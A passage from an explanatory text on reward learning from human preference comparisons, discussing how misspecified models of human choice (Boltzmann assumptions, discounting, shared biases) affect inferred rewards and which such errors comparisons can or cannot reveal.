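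Skalse and Abate point out that their proof about small changes relies on rewards close to zero, which may be unlikely in practice. When rewards are that small, the person hardly cares which trajectory they get, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. This makes the result less alarming, but the problem with a wrong discount factor doesn't depend on such small rewards.

The optimistic results show that small model errors are often harmless, but not that current models have only small errors. Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that treating a biased person as a Boltzmann chooser can be a large error. The only real people in these studies were the ten who played Lunar Lander, where the researchers knew the goal in advance. The evidence is therefore a stronger reason to improve the current models than to trust them.

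Some errors are easier to detect than others. Researchers can find an error in the curve that converts score differences into choice probabilities by comparing three clips and checking whether the inferred difference between A and B plus the one between B and C equals the one between A and C. They can detect whether people forget earlier steps by showing the same steps in a different order, since undiscounted partial return would give both clips the same score. But if everyone overvalues robots that lift their feet high, a reward function that includes foot height can fit their choices, and more comparisons of the same kind won't reveal the mistake.
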